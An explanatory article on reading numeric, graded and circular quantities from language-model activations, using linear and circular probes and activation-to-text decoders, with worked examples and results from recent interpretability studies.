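# Reading continuous quantities from language-model activations with text decoders

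## Hidden states, probes and decoders that answer in words

Activation-to-language decoders are language models that take another language model's internal state as input and describe it in ordinary text. They belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and the main families appeared between January 2024 and May 2026. Most tests of these decoders have concerned categories, such as which secret word a model is hiding or whether a film review is favourable. Quantities have had much less attention. A model's internal state may hold a price when it processes an invoice, or an hour of the day when it processes a diary. A decoder that can name the topic of such a text may not be able to recover the value, or may recover it only roughly.

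### From text to activations

A tokenizer cuts a language model's input text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, groups of digits) from a fixed vocabulary, and the model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers; Mistral-7B, a small open model, has 32. Each layer has an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention module moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at the word "it" can carry information about a noun several words back. The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers often associate it with retrieving facts.

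Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each one adds its output to the vector that is already there, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express with an equation that simplifies to this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is what that layer's attention module adds, and M(ℓ) is what its MLP adds. (The equation leaves out some rescaling steps.) So h(ℓ) equals the original token vector h(0) plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token is chosen using those probabilities.

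An activation, or hidden state, is the residual stream vector at one token position after one layer. In the models discussed here, it depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. In the sentence "The hall held 112 people", the activation at "people" can therefore contain the figure, but the activation at "held" cannot, unless the figure can be inferred from earlier text. The activation at a given position also differs between layers, such as layer 3 and layer 25. Like any vector, an activation has a direction and a length, called its norm.

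### What it means for an activation to contain something

An activation typically has thousands of entries and no labels. To say that it contains a price means, in practice, that some procedure can recover the price from the vector alone, including from vectors that played no part in setting up the procedure. The usual procedure is a probe, a small model that researchers train on activations for which they already know the answer. The model that supplies the activations is the target model, and ordinary probing leaves it unchanged. For a quantity y, a linear probe computes the estimate

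ŷ = w · h + b

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. Training sets the weights and b so that the errors on the labelled examples are small.

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained probes of this kind to predict the base-2 logarithm of a written number from its activations. An output of 6.8 stands for 2 to the power 6.8, or about 111, and an output of 6.6 stands for about 97. Their work also relies on the distinction between a number and a numeral, the written form of the number. "570" and "5.7 × 10²" are two numerals for one number. A probe that returns nearly the same value for both at least does not depend on one written form.

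As Barez and colleagues point out, a successful probe does not establish that the target model uses the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and ignored by later layers. A flexible enough probe can also compute the property itself from other information in the activation, even if the activation does not encode the property in any interesting sense. One common check is to train the same probe again with random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is poor evidence about the activation. The risk that a probe computes the property itself is also a reason to prefer linear probes, which have less capacity to do so.

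### How a decoder differs from a probe

A decoder starts from the same vector. A researcher inserts the activation into the decoder's computation at a placeholder token (a step known as injection), generally next to an instruction or question in plain words, and the decoder generates text. The researcher does not have to specify the possible answers beforehand. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) classes probes among the "fixed-inventory" methods, which can produce only outputs that the researcher specified. A probe for the year of an event returns a year, even when the more important fact about the passage is that it describes a flood.

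Decoders compare less well with probes on quantities than on topics. Because a probe answers one narrow question, its output has a unit, a scale and a measurable error. If it returns 111 when the true value is 112, a researcher can run it on a thousand activations and plot the estimates against the true values. A decoder returns a sentence, which may contain a figure or only a phrase such as "a large crowd". The sentence can also be false. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes incomplete and hallucinated output as a general problem with existing decoders. However, a probe needs labelled examples for every new question. A researcher who wants one known quantity from many activations is probably better off with a probe. The case for a decoder is strongest when nobody thought of the quantity in advance.

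### The decoder families, 2024 to 2026

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, January 2024) took a hidden state from one prompt and patched it into another, such as "Tell me facts about X", with the state in the place of X. A language model with no additional training then continued the text.

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) followed in March 2024 with a similar method, in which a model summarises or repeats a "message" that is actually one of its own hidden states. The method requires no training, and the paper presented this as an advantage over linear probes, which need extensive data and cover only a small set of concepts.

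*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, December 2024) made decoding a supervised task by fine-tuning a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, such as questions about the tone of an assistant told to talk like a pirate.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) extends LatentQA to a much broader set of training tasks, including yes-or-no classification and predicting the words that came before or after the activation. The training used about a million examples and was meant to produce a single decoder that can answer arbitrary questions, including ones very unlike those it was trained on.

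A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer, which writes a text about an activation, and a reconstructor, which predicts the activation from that text alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained the two models together to make the predicted activation resemble the original. The content of the text therefore depends on what helps the reconstruction, not on a question.

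All five put a language model with knowledge of its own between the activation and the answer. Suppose that a decoder receives the activation at "Eiffel Tower" and, when asked for a height, produces "330 metres". The activation may have held the height, or it may have held only the identity of the tower, with the decoder supplying the rest. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, computation after the patch can add information. A correct answer therefore shows that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of that computation, but does not guarantee that the state stored all of it. The method does exclude any further flow of information from the original prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a related shortcut, called text inversion, in which a trained decoder may reconstruct the text that the target model received and infer the answer from that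 text. This matters a good deal for numbers, because the figure one asks about is often in the text a few tokens away.

### Four kinds of variable

What counts as a good answer depends on the kind of variable. A category, such as the language of a letter, has values with no order. If the letter is in Portuguese, "Spanish" and "Thai" are both simply wrong.

A graded quantity, such as the price of a train ticket, has ordered values that can be closer together or farther apart. If a ticket costs €40, an estimate of €42 is a small error and €400 is a large one, and any sensible score has to reflect that difference.

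A circular quantity is a graded quantity that returns to its starting point, such as the hour on a clock. Eleven at night and one in the morning are two hours apart, but 23 and 1 differ by 22, so ordinary subtraction gives the wrong error. The standard example in interpretability is the day of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) identified circular arrangements of the days inside language models. However, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring.

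An intensity is the strength with which a concept is present, such as how angry a letter of complaint is. One letter can be angrier than another, as with a graded quantity, but anger has no agreed unit. For example, a clinical psychologist calibrated by hand the scenes in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of short emotional scenes for interpretability experiments, contrasting a discovered betrayal that has irreversible consequences with irritation that builds over a working day. The scenes are designed to distinguish whether internal representations of an emotion grow with its intensity or stay much the same for every case of that emotion, but the paper does not test this. If the representations stay much the same, a decoder could name the anger correctly but be unable to judge its strength from the activation.

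A single prompt can involve more than one of these. Anthropic's summary of *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user reports having taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and an internal direction associated with "afraid" becomes more active as the dose rises to dangerous levels. The dose is a graded quantity and the alarm is an intensity. If a decoder's output describes grave concern, it gives readers some information about the alarm but almost nothing about the number of milligrams.

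### Smooth activations and discrete text

The entries of an activation are, for practical purposes, continuous, so a small increase in a ticket price can shift the activation slightly. A text decoder's output is discrete, because the decoder produces one token at a time from a finite vocabulary. There is no whole number between "112" and "113" for it to write. It can write decimals, but it has to predict each additional digit correctly.

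Tokenizers add a further complication because they split numerals in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) confirms that "100" is one token in Llama-3 and three in Qwen. In Qwen, going from 99 to 100 therefore changes every digit and adds a token, although the value rises by only about one per cent.

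Tokenizers differ in where they start dividing long numerals into chunks. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Arcee, describes a tokenizer that groups digits from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567, and each three-digit chunk has a consistent place value. For two of Anthropic's Claude models, the token counts in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) are consistent with groups of three from the left, which would give 123, 456 and 7. The opening chunk "123" would then stand for 1.23 million in this numeral but 123 thousand in 123456. A decoder with such a tokenizer writes the leading digits first, and the number's order of magnitude depends on how many digits follow.

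Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, observe that cross-entropy, the standard training loss for language models, treats number tokens as unordered categories, so it penalizes confusing 3 with 4 as much as confusing 3 with 7. The probes of Yuchi and colleagues are evidence that models nonetheless represent the size of numbers internally. But training a decoder on question-and-answer pairs with this loss does not reward it for a figure that is nearly right.

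Suppose a researcher takes the activation at "people" from the example of the hall with 112 people, injects it into two decoders, and asks each how many people there were. One answers "about a hundred" and the other answers "112". Both would pass as true in conversation, but they make different claims. "About a hundred" covers a range with no stated limits and would fit 96 or 104 people just as well. Taken as an estimate of 100, it is 11 per cent too low. "112" rules out even 111 and 113. If there had been 104 people, "112" would have been the worse answer, wrong by 8 instead of 4. Scoring by exact match would fail the first decoder, while accepting anything within 15 per cent would pass both and not record the difference between them.

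The more precise answer is not necessarily better evidence about the activation. The second decoder may have recovered "112" as a string of characters, by text inversion, without using any internal representation of size. The first may have accurately described a magnitude that the target model represents only roughly, or it may have guessed a round number that suits most halls. A single answer is not enough to tell which of these happened. Suppose the researcher changes the sentence to 96, 104 and then 300 people. A decoder that answers "about a hundred" for the first two and "about three hundred" for the last is tracking the quantity coarsely, though the test does not show how. If it answers "about a hundred" all three times, it is not tracking the quantity.

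## Measuring a magnitude with a probe first

Suppose a decoder receives the activation at "people" from "The hall held 112 people" and outputs "a well-attended public event". The output has no number in it, either because the activation contained none or because the decoder left it out. Querying the decoder again is unlikely to show which, because a second vague output would have the same two explanations. A probe for attendance provides independent evidence. If it recovers the figures from new activations of the same kind, the information was available and the decoder failed to report it.

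Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found this kind of failure in TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates an activation at any layer into the tokens the model is likely to produce. They put numbers of two to six tokens into news text and tried to recover each number's earlier tokens from the activation at its last token. TunedLens could not recover tokens more than two positions back, and was only about 50 per cent accurate within that range. A probe designed for numbers recovered the immediately preceding token 99 per cent of the time, although its accuracy also fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. Anyone using only TunedLens would have concluded that much of the number was missing from the activation.

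### Fitting the probe

The usual method for numbers comes from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024). The researcher first runs the target model on many texts that contain known numbers and, at each layer, saves the activation at the last token of each numeral. Earlier tokens are unsuitable because the model has not yet read the whole numeral. For example, if each digit is its own token, the activation at the "3" in "1234" can reflect only the "123" read so far.

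Next, the researcher replaces each value with its base-2 logarithm. Otherwise, if the numbers run from ten to a billion, errors on the largest ones would dominate the fit.

The third step is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (log₂ xᵢ − w · hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where hᵢ is the activation for the i-th numeral and xᵢ is its true value. The first part is the total squared error. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A probe on a typical activation has thousands of weights, and without some restraint it will fit accidents of the training examples.

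Finally, the researcher tests the probe on examples kept out of the fitting. One held-out set serves to choose the best layer and another provides the reported score, so that the choice of layer does not inflate the result. The most common score is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the true log value, ŷᵢ the estimate and ȳ the average of the true log values. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always returns the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

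R² can be very high even when individual estimates are rough, because it compares the errors with the spread of the values. If the true values are spread evenly on a log scale between ten and a billion, an R² of 0.998 still allows a typical error of about 27 per cent. Zhu and colleagues found high R² at every layer of the Llama 2 and Mistral models they examined, yet fewer than half of the estimates came within 1 per cent of the true number. The median relative error is therefore worth reporting as well. It is 2^m − 1, where m is the median absolute error in log₂ units, so a median error of 0.25 gives 2^0.25 − 1, or about 19 per cent.

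### Probed values and spoken answers

Yuchi and colleagues applied this method to questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", in which only one number is in scientific notation. They generated 11,200 such questions with numbers of two to nine digits and used 8,000 for training. In Mistral-7B, a single probe covering both notations reached an R² above 0.998 and a median relative error of about 2.3 per cent.

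Yuchi and colleagues point out that this precision depended on the narrow format of the questions. When they trained a probe only on ordinary decimals and tested it on scientific notation, R² fell to 0.56. When they trained on scientific notation and tested on decimals, it fell to 0.34. On numerals from arXiv papers, the best Mistral probe had an R² of 0.51 and a median relative error of 19.06 per cent, which for a true value of 112 means an estimate of about 94 or 133. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers have many roles and that the model may represent these in different parts of the activation, so one linear probe cannot read them all. The arXiv result is probably the better guide to how well a decoder could do on ordinary text.

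They then compared what a probe could extract with what the models answered in words. They trained the probe, a linear classifier, to predict which number was larger from the activation at the end of the question. To get the models' own answers, they gave each model one worked example and then the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new questions, where guessing would score about 50. It lists the seven open models from the widest gap between probe and model answers to the narrowest.

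| Model | Probe | Spoken answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.44 | 50.81 | 47.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.44 | 50.00 | 46.44 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.50 | 53.44 | 40.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.81 | 55.06 | 39.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 8B) | 95.62 | 57.81 | 37.81 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Qwen 7B) | 97.38 | 64.19 | 33.19 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.88 | 70.00 | 28.88 |

(GPT-4.1 scored 94.19 in words and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 92.12, but OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the activations that a probe would need.)

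So a model's activations can contain the answer to a question that the model gets wrong. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the probe was trained on 8,000 examples and the models were shown only one demonstration before answering. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number regardless of the values, which looks more like a failure to understand the task than an inability to compare numbers. When the researchers fine-tuned the seven open models on the same training questions, the average accuracy of the models' answers rose from 57.33 to 91.61 per cent. Adding the classifier's error to the training objective raised it further, to 94.83. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the models turned activations into words, which training can improve. The same may well be true of decoders. If so, an untrained method such as Patchscopes would understate what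 an activation contains by more than a trained one would.

The study also shows why the probe should be tested on the same task as the decoder. One way to find the larger of two numbers is to estimate each with the regression probe and compare the estimates. This works when the numbers are far apart, but accuracy falls once they differ by less than a factor of two, and it is no better than chance when they are within about 15 per cent of each other. The classifier also lost accuracy on close pairs, but much less so for four of the seven open models. A researcher who plans to use a decoder to find which of two prices is higher needs a probe trained on the comparison, because estimating each price separately would give too low a baseline for the decoder.

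Units raise a similar problem. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on comparisons such as 110 cm against 1.2 m. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two quantities were nearly equal. In these close cases, the true difference in length explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences, while two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained about 76 per cent. This is evidence against the model first converting both lengths exactly to a common scale. So recovering "110" from an activation with a probe does not show that the activation contains a length of 1.1 metres. If a decoder fails to report the length, the activation may have contained only the numeral and the unit.

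### How models store numbers

Using a linear probe assumes that the value rises along some direction in the activation. The best evidence for this concerns facts about people and places. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) prompted Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and predicted its answers from the activations at their names. They used partial least squares, a form of regression that first reduces the activation to a few directions that vary together with the answer. Seven directions were enough for an R² of 0.91, while the same method failed on shuffled years and on random vectors. When they moved the activation for a new person along one of these directions, the stated birth year shifted steadily later or earlier, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between the size of the move and the year.

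However, the directions were not very specific. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, a push intended for one property had an average correlation of 0.65 with that property and 0.53 with unrelated ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a shared scale from small to large, which represents a year or a population depending on the context. A decoder reading such a scale might correctly report that something is large but attach the size to the wrong property.

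Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argue instead that models store numbers digit by digit. They first examined arithmetic errors. When the correct answer to a sum is 833 and Llama 3 8B gets it wrong, it is more likely to produce 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. They then trained a separate probe for each digit place. Each probe arranges the ten digits around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0. On held-out numbers below about 2,000, these probes recovered every digit 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A single circular probe for the whole value was exactly right less than 1 per cent of the time.

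The last comparison is a strict test of the single probe, which must distinguish 2,000 positions on one circle, each less than a fifth of a degree wide, to be exactly right. The probe could fail this test and still place most numbers close to their true value. Levy and Geva also changed digits directly, for example turning the tens digit of 375 halfway round its circle to make 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and came close in about half of cases. They accept that a model may represent the same number in several ways.

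A repeating pattern is also weaker evidence for digit-wise storage than it once seemed. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in all the language models they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. But in some of these models a linear probe could not recover the last digit. Models also differ in how much these patterns affect their output. According to *Beyond the Readout* (2026), the directions that best match the patterns account for 84 per cent of the effect on the number that Llama 3.1 8B produces, but only 23 per cent in Gemma4-12B.

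The other main proposal concerns spacing. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tests whether the distance between two numbers' activations follows their difference or their ratio. (Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the starting amount.) Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. At the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct where the pattern was strongest, the difference in logarithms explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for the plain difference. Logarithmic spacing, in which 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200, also fitted better at each of the 16 later layers in both main models. This agrees with the work of Zhu and colleagues. Their title includes the word "linearly", but their probes predict the logarithm.

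The result is less informative about digits. Cacioli compared the effects of a number's magnitude and its digit count, and magnitude explained far more. But Levy and Geva are concerned with which digits a number has, and Cacioli's numbers were poorly suited to testing that, because 15 is the only multi-digit number among them that doesn't end in zero. A model could store 833 digit by digit and still produce Cacioli's pattern for round numbers.

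The accounts are compatible, and different ones may well hold for different tasks. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct arranges numbers along a curve but mostly relies on a single direction for each number when it compares two of them. The model may need a more precise representation for addition, because every digit affects the answer.

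A decoder should make different mistakes under each account, although none of these studies tested a text decoder. If the true value is 833 and the decoder reads a position along one direction, its wrong answers should be near misses such as 829 or 840. If the positions are spaced logarithmically, the misses should also grow with the number, so a decoder that is typically off by 8 at 833 would be off by about 80,000 at 8.3 million. If the decoder reads separate digits, it should sometimes answer 633 or 823, and an error of 200 need not be rarer than an error of 1. The average error would not show this difference, so it helps to examine individual wrong answers.

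Digit errors do not prove that the target model stores digits, though, because the decoder writes its answer in digits and can get one wrong even after reading the magnitude well. Text inversion could produce the same mistake if the decoder recovers the original numeral imperfectly. If a per-digit probe on the same activations makes the same error in the same place, the error probably comes from the activation.

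### When a high score means little

Cacioli also fitted a ridge probe to the activations for the 26 numbers, and R² was 1.0 at every layer. Each activation vector has 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,096 weights with which to satisfy 26 equations of the form w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ. Infinitely many sets of weights almost always satisfy all 26, and a light ridge penalty changes the fit very little. The probe would fit just as well if someone shuffled the labels or replaced the activations with random vectors, so the perfect score doesn't show which layers represent magnitude.

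Thousands of training examples reduce overfitting but do not eliminate it. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026), ridge probes trained on 4,000 activations predicted the order of magnitude of numbers in web text. R² exceeded 0.93 on the training data in all three models, but on new data it was 0.54, 0.55 and 0.69 at each model's best layer. In the deeper layers of one model, Gemma-2-9B, R² on new data was below zero, so guessing the average of the true values every time would have been more accurate than using the probe.

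The first remedy is to test on values absent from the probe's training data. New sentences are not enough, because if "112" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a probe can memorise the value that goes with that token without using any representation of size. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by probing the vectors that models assign to the tokens 0 to 999 before the first layer. Each number has only one such vector, so every number in the test set was new to the probe. The probes also scored zero on two controls, random vectors and the real vectors in shuffled order.

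The test should include new contexts too. Štefánik and colleagues trained some probes on arithmetic templates and others on natural sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. The probes trained on natural sentences worked on both kinds of text, while those trained on templates worked only on templates. A researcher who calibrates a probe on sentences like "The number 112 is a quantity" and then applies it to invoices is likely to underestimate what the activations contain.

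Even a probe that passes these tests may be reading a related quantity. If every ticket to the hall costs €10, a probe for attendance could succeed by reading ticket revenue. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied this problem in two-digit addition and multiplication, where the related quantities are known. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can work by reading that intermediate product. By their criterion, they could recover a quantity in 89 per cent of the combinations of model, task, layer and quantity they tried. They then removed the related quantities from the activations and checked whether the geometric pattern they had found for the quantity became clearer. By this test, 81 per cent of the patterns came from a related quantity. The test also attributes a pattern to a related quantity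 when the model's representation of the original quantity is the sum of its representations of the related ones, so the true share may be lower. For invoices, the practical solution is to vary the price and the number of items independently.

The remaining remedy is to change the activation and watch the output. Having found the probe's weights w, the researcher adds a multiple of that direction while the model is running:

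h′ = h + α w/‖w‖

The number α sets the size of the push. If the model uses this direction, a positive push should make it produce larger numbers. A push of the same size in a random direction serves as a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's answer. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B towards larger sums at six consecutive layers and obtained a larger answer 73 per cent of the time at best, well above the controls. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the result is evidence that the push works in the expected direction, but not that the scale is accurate. When Levy and Geva adapted the method to aim at a specific number, the model produced that number less than 1 per cent of the time.

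Such tests can also give different results at different layers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli found that a push along the magnitude direction at layer 5 affected comparisons about four times as much as pushes in ten random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Even at layer 5, the push shifted the model's probabilities by only 2.8 percentage points. The direction also came from the probe with too many weights, though Cacioli confirmed that it matched the main axis along which the activations varied.

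A probe does not have to pass this last test to be useful for judging a decoder. If the figure is present in the activation, the decoder could in principle find it, even if the target model does not use it. The test becomes necessary for stronger claims, such as that a model approved an invoice because it represented the total as small.

A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information, because it has the wrong form. Kadlčík and colleagues found that linear probes, including one that predicts the logarithm, were poor at recovering exact integers. A probe built from waves of different lengths recovered them almost perfectly from the same vectors in most models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, where the wave-based probe did badly. That model must still represent the numbers somehow, because it made errors on only 0.05 per cent of additions.

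The form of the probe also matters for numbers that a model has not yet written. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and tried to predict the model's next value before it produced any digits. Their probe first estimates the order of magnitude and then the value within that range, using small neural networks in place of linear weights. It identified the order of magnitude correctly more than 90 per cent of the time and did clearly better than a standard network that predicts the value in one step. If a linear probe finds nothing, the next step is to try a per-digit, wave-based or two-stage probe before concluding that the activations contain no quantity for a text decoder to report.

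## Measuring a position on a circle or curve

A linear probe for magnitude fits one direction along which the value rises. One direction cannot keep the days of the week in order and also put Sunday next to Monday, but a model can do both by arranging the days in a ring, which takes two directions.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found such rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few components from a large learned dictionary, and grouped the dictionary entries that pointed in similar directions. A few of the groups represented the days of the week or the months, in calendar order around a circle.

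To test whether models use the rings, the researchers wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. The researchers then took the activation at the weekday's token, moved its point on the ring to another day's position, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, so the ring carried most of the information about the day that the model needed. GPT-2 also has the rings but got only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts right, so having a ring doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

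### The circular probe

A circular probe predicts two numbers instead of one. Number the days from k = 0 for Monday to k = 6 for Sunday, so that each day has the angle θ = 360° × k/7. The probe estimates the cosine and the sine of this angle from the activation h, with separate weights for each:

ĉ = w₁ · h + b₁

ŝ = w₂ · h + b₂

Training brings ĉ and ŝ as close as possible to cos θ and sin θ on the labelled examples. The two outputs then give an estimated angle:

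θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ)

The function atan2 returns the direction of the point (ĉ, ŝ) as seen from the centre of the circle. An ordinary arctangent of ŝ/ĉ would not be enough, because it gives the same result for a point and for the one directly opposite. Some software returns angles between −180° and 180°, in which case one adds 360° to the negative ones. The error, measured the short way round, is

e = min(|θ − θ̂|, 360° − |θ − θ̂|)

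Suppose the true day is Sunday, at 308.6°, and the probe returns ĉ = 0.95 and ŝ = 0.10, which gives an estimated angle of 6.0°. The error is 57.4° measured the short way around the circle, not the 302.6° given by plain subtraction. Neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, so the probe is wrong by about 1.1 days, and the nearest day to its estimate is Monday. atan2 discards the point's distance from the centre, which is about 0.96 here, but the angle means very little when that distance is close to zero.

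The average of e over many examples is the mean absolute angular deviation, one of the measures in *ANGLE* (2026), which presents a neural network for predicting circular outcomes. Random guessing gives an average of 90°, which is 1.75 days on the weekly ring or six hours on a 24-hour clock. A probe that always answers "Wednesday" does about as well as random guessing if all seven days are equally common in the test.

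A circular probe for days of the week is easy to overfit because there are only seven values. The average activations for the seven days will generally span six dimensions, and a linear probe with access to all six can map the seven points to any positions. It could fit a ring in alphabetical order just as well as one in calendar order. Engels and colleagues limited the problem by reducing the activations to their five main directions of variation before fitting the probe. Holding out one day is a stricter test, but it leaves only six values for training, as Štefánik and colleagues point out. Their probes, which also use sines and cosines, still recovered held-out days and months with high accuracy from the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer.

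Another check, which needs no probe, is to find the shortest closed route that visits each of the seven weekday points once. Of the 360 possible routes, the shortest followed calendar order for every weekday ring that Gupta and colleagues fitted in *Spokes, not a Ring*.

The choice of token and layer matters as well, because a model may hold a circular quantity in a form that isn't circular. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as which month is six months after August, and found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When the relevant part of a layer-18 activation was copied from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never a month. The model's representation of the sum has a repeating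 base-10 pattern, related to the digit circles that Levy and Geva probed for.

A circular probe could not reliably recover the answer from the final token of these questions until layers 22 to 25, though it recovered the starting month from that month's token at every stage of the network. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, since the model can get the starting day or month from the ring even if it does not add by moving around it. A researcher who tried a circular probe only at layer 18 of the final token would wrongly conclude that the model had not yet worked out the answer. A decoder given the same activation might output "14", which an ordinary scoring rule for months would mark wrong.

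### Curves that bend through several dimensions

Rings are one example of what researchers call representation manifolds, the shapes that activations trace out as a quantity changes gradually. A timeline produces a curve with two ends, and a yearly cycle produces a closed loop. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

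Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the set of values that a concept can take and the distances between them. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year. They assume that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If the similarity of two nearby activations also depends only on the distance between their values, then distance along the curve of activations is proportional to distance between values. Straight-line distance in activation space does not have this property, because a straight line can cut across the inside of a loop.

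Their examples fit this picture fairly well. In vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, and the dates of the year also formed a loop. The years of the twentieth century formed a curve in GPT-2, and their order along it matched chronological order with a rank correlation above 0.99. None of these shapes was a neat circle or a straight line. Even the weekday ring in Mistral, which looks flat in two dimensions, bends through a third.

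*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of such a curve, examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where lines break in text of a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, which need not appear anywhere in the text, and its input tokens aren't labelled with their length. The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

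Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer-2 activations at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve, not a straight line. Six dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variation among them. A linear probe for the count still reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1, because the count rises steadily in one direction while the curve bends in the others.

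The researchers give two reasons for the bending. The first is resolution, or how easily neighbouring counts can be told apart. Representing 150 counts on a straight line requires either a vector for 150 that is far longer than the vector for 1, or gaps so small that noise blurs neighbouring counts together. The model also rescales activations between steps, which removes much of the benefit of making vectors longer. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep the counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

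The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width of the line of text. It represents the width on a similar curve, and some attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) rotate one curve onto the other with a small offset. The two therefore match best when the count is slightly below the width and the line of text is almost full. If each quantity lay on a single straight line, the same operation would multiply them, and the product would have no obvious threshold for starting a new line of text.

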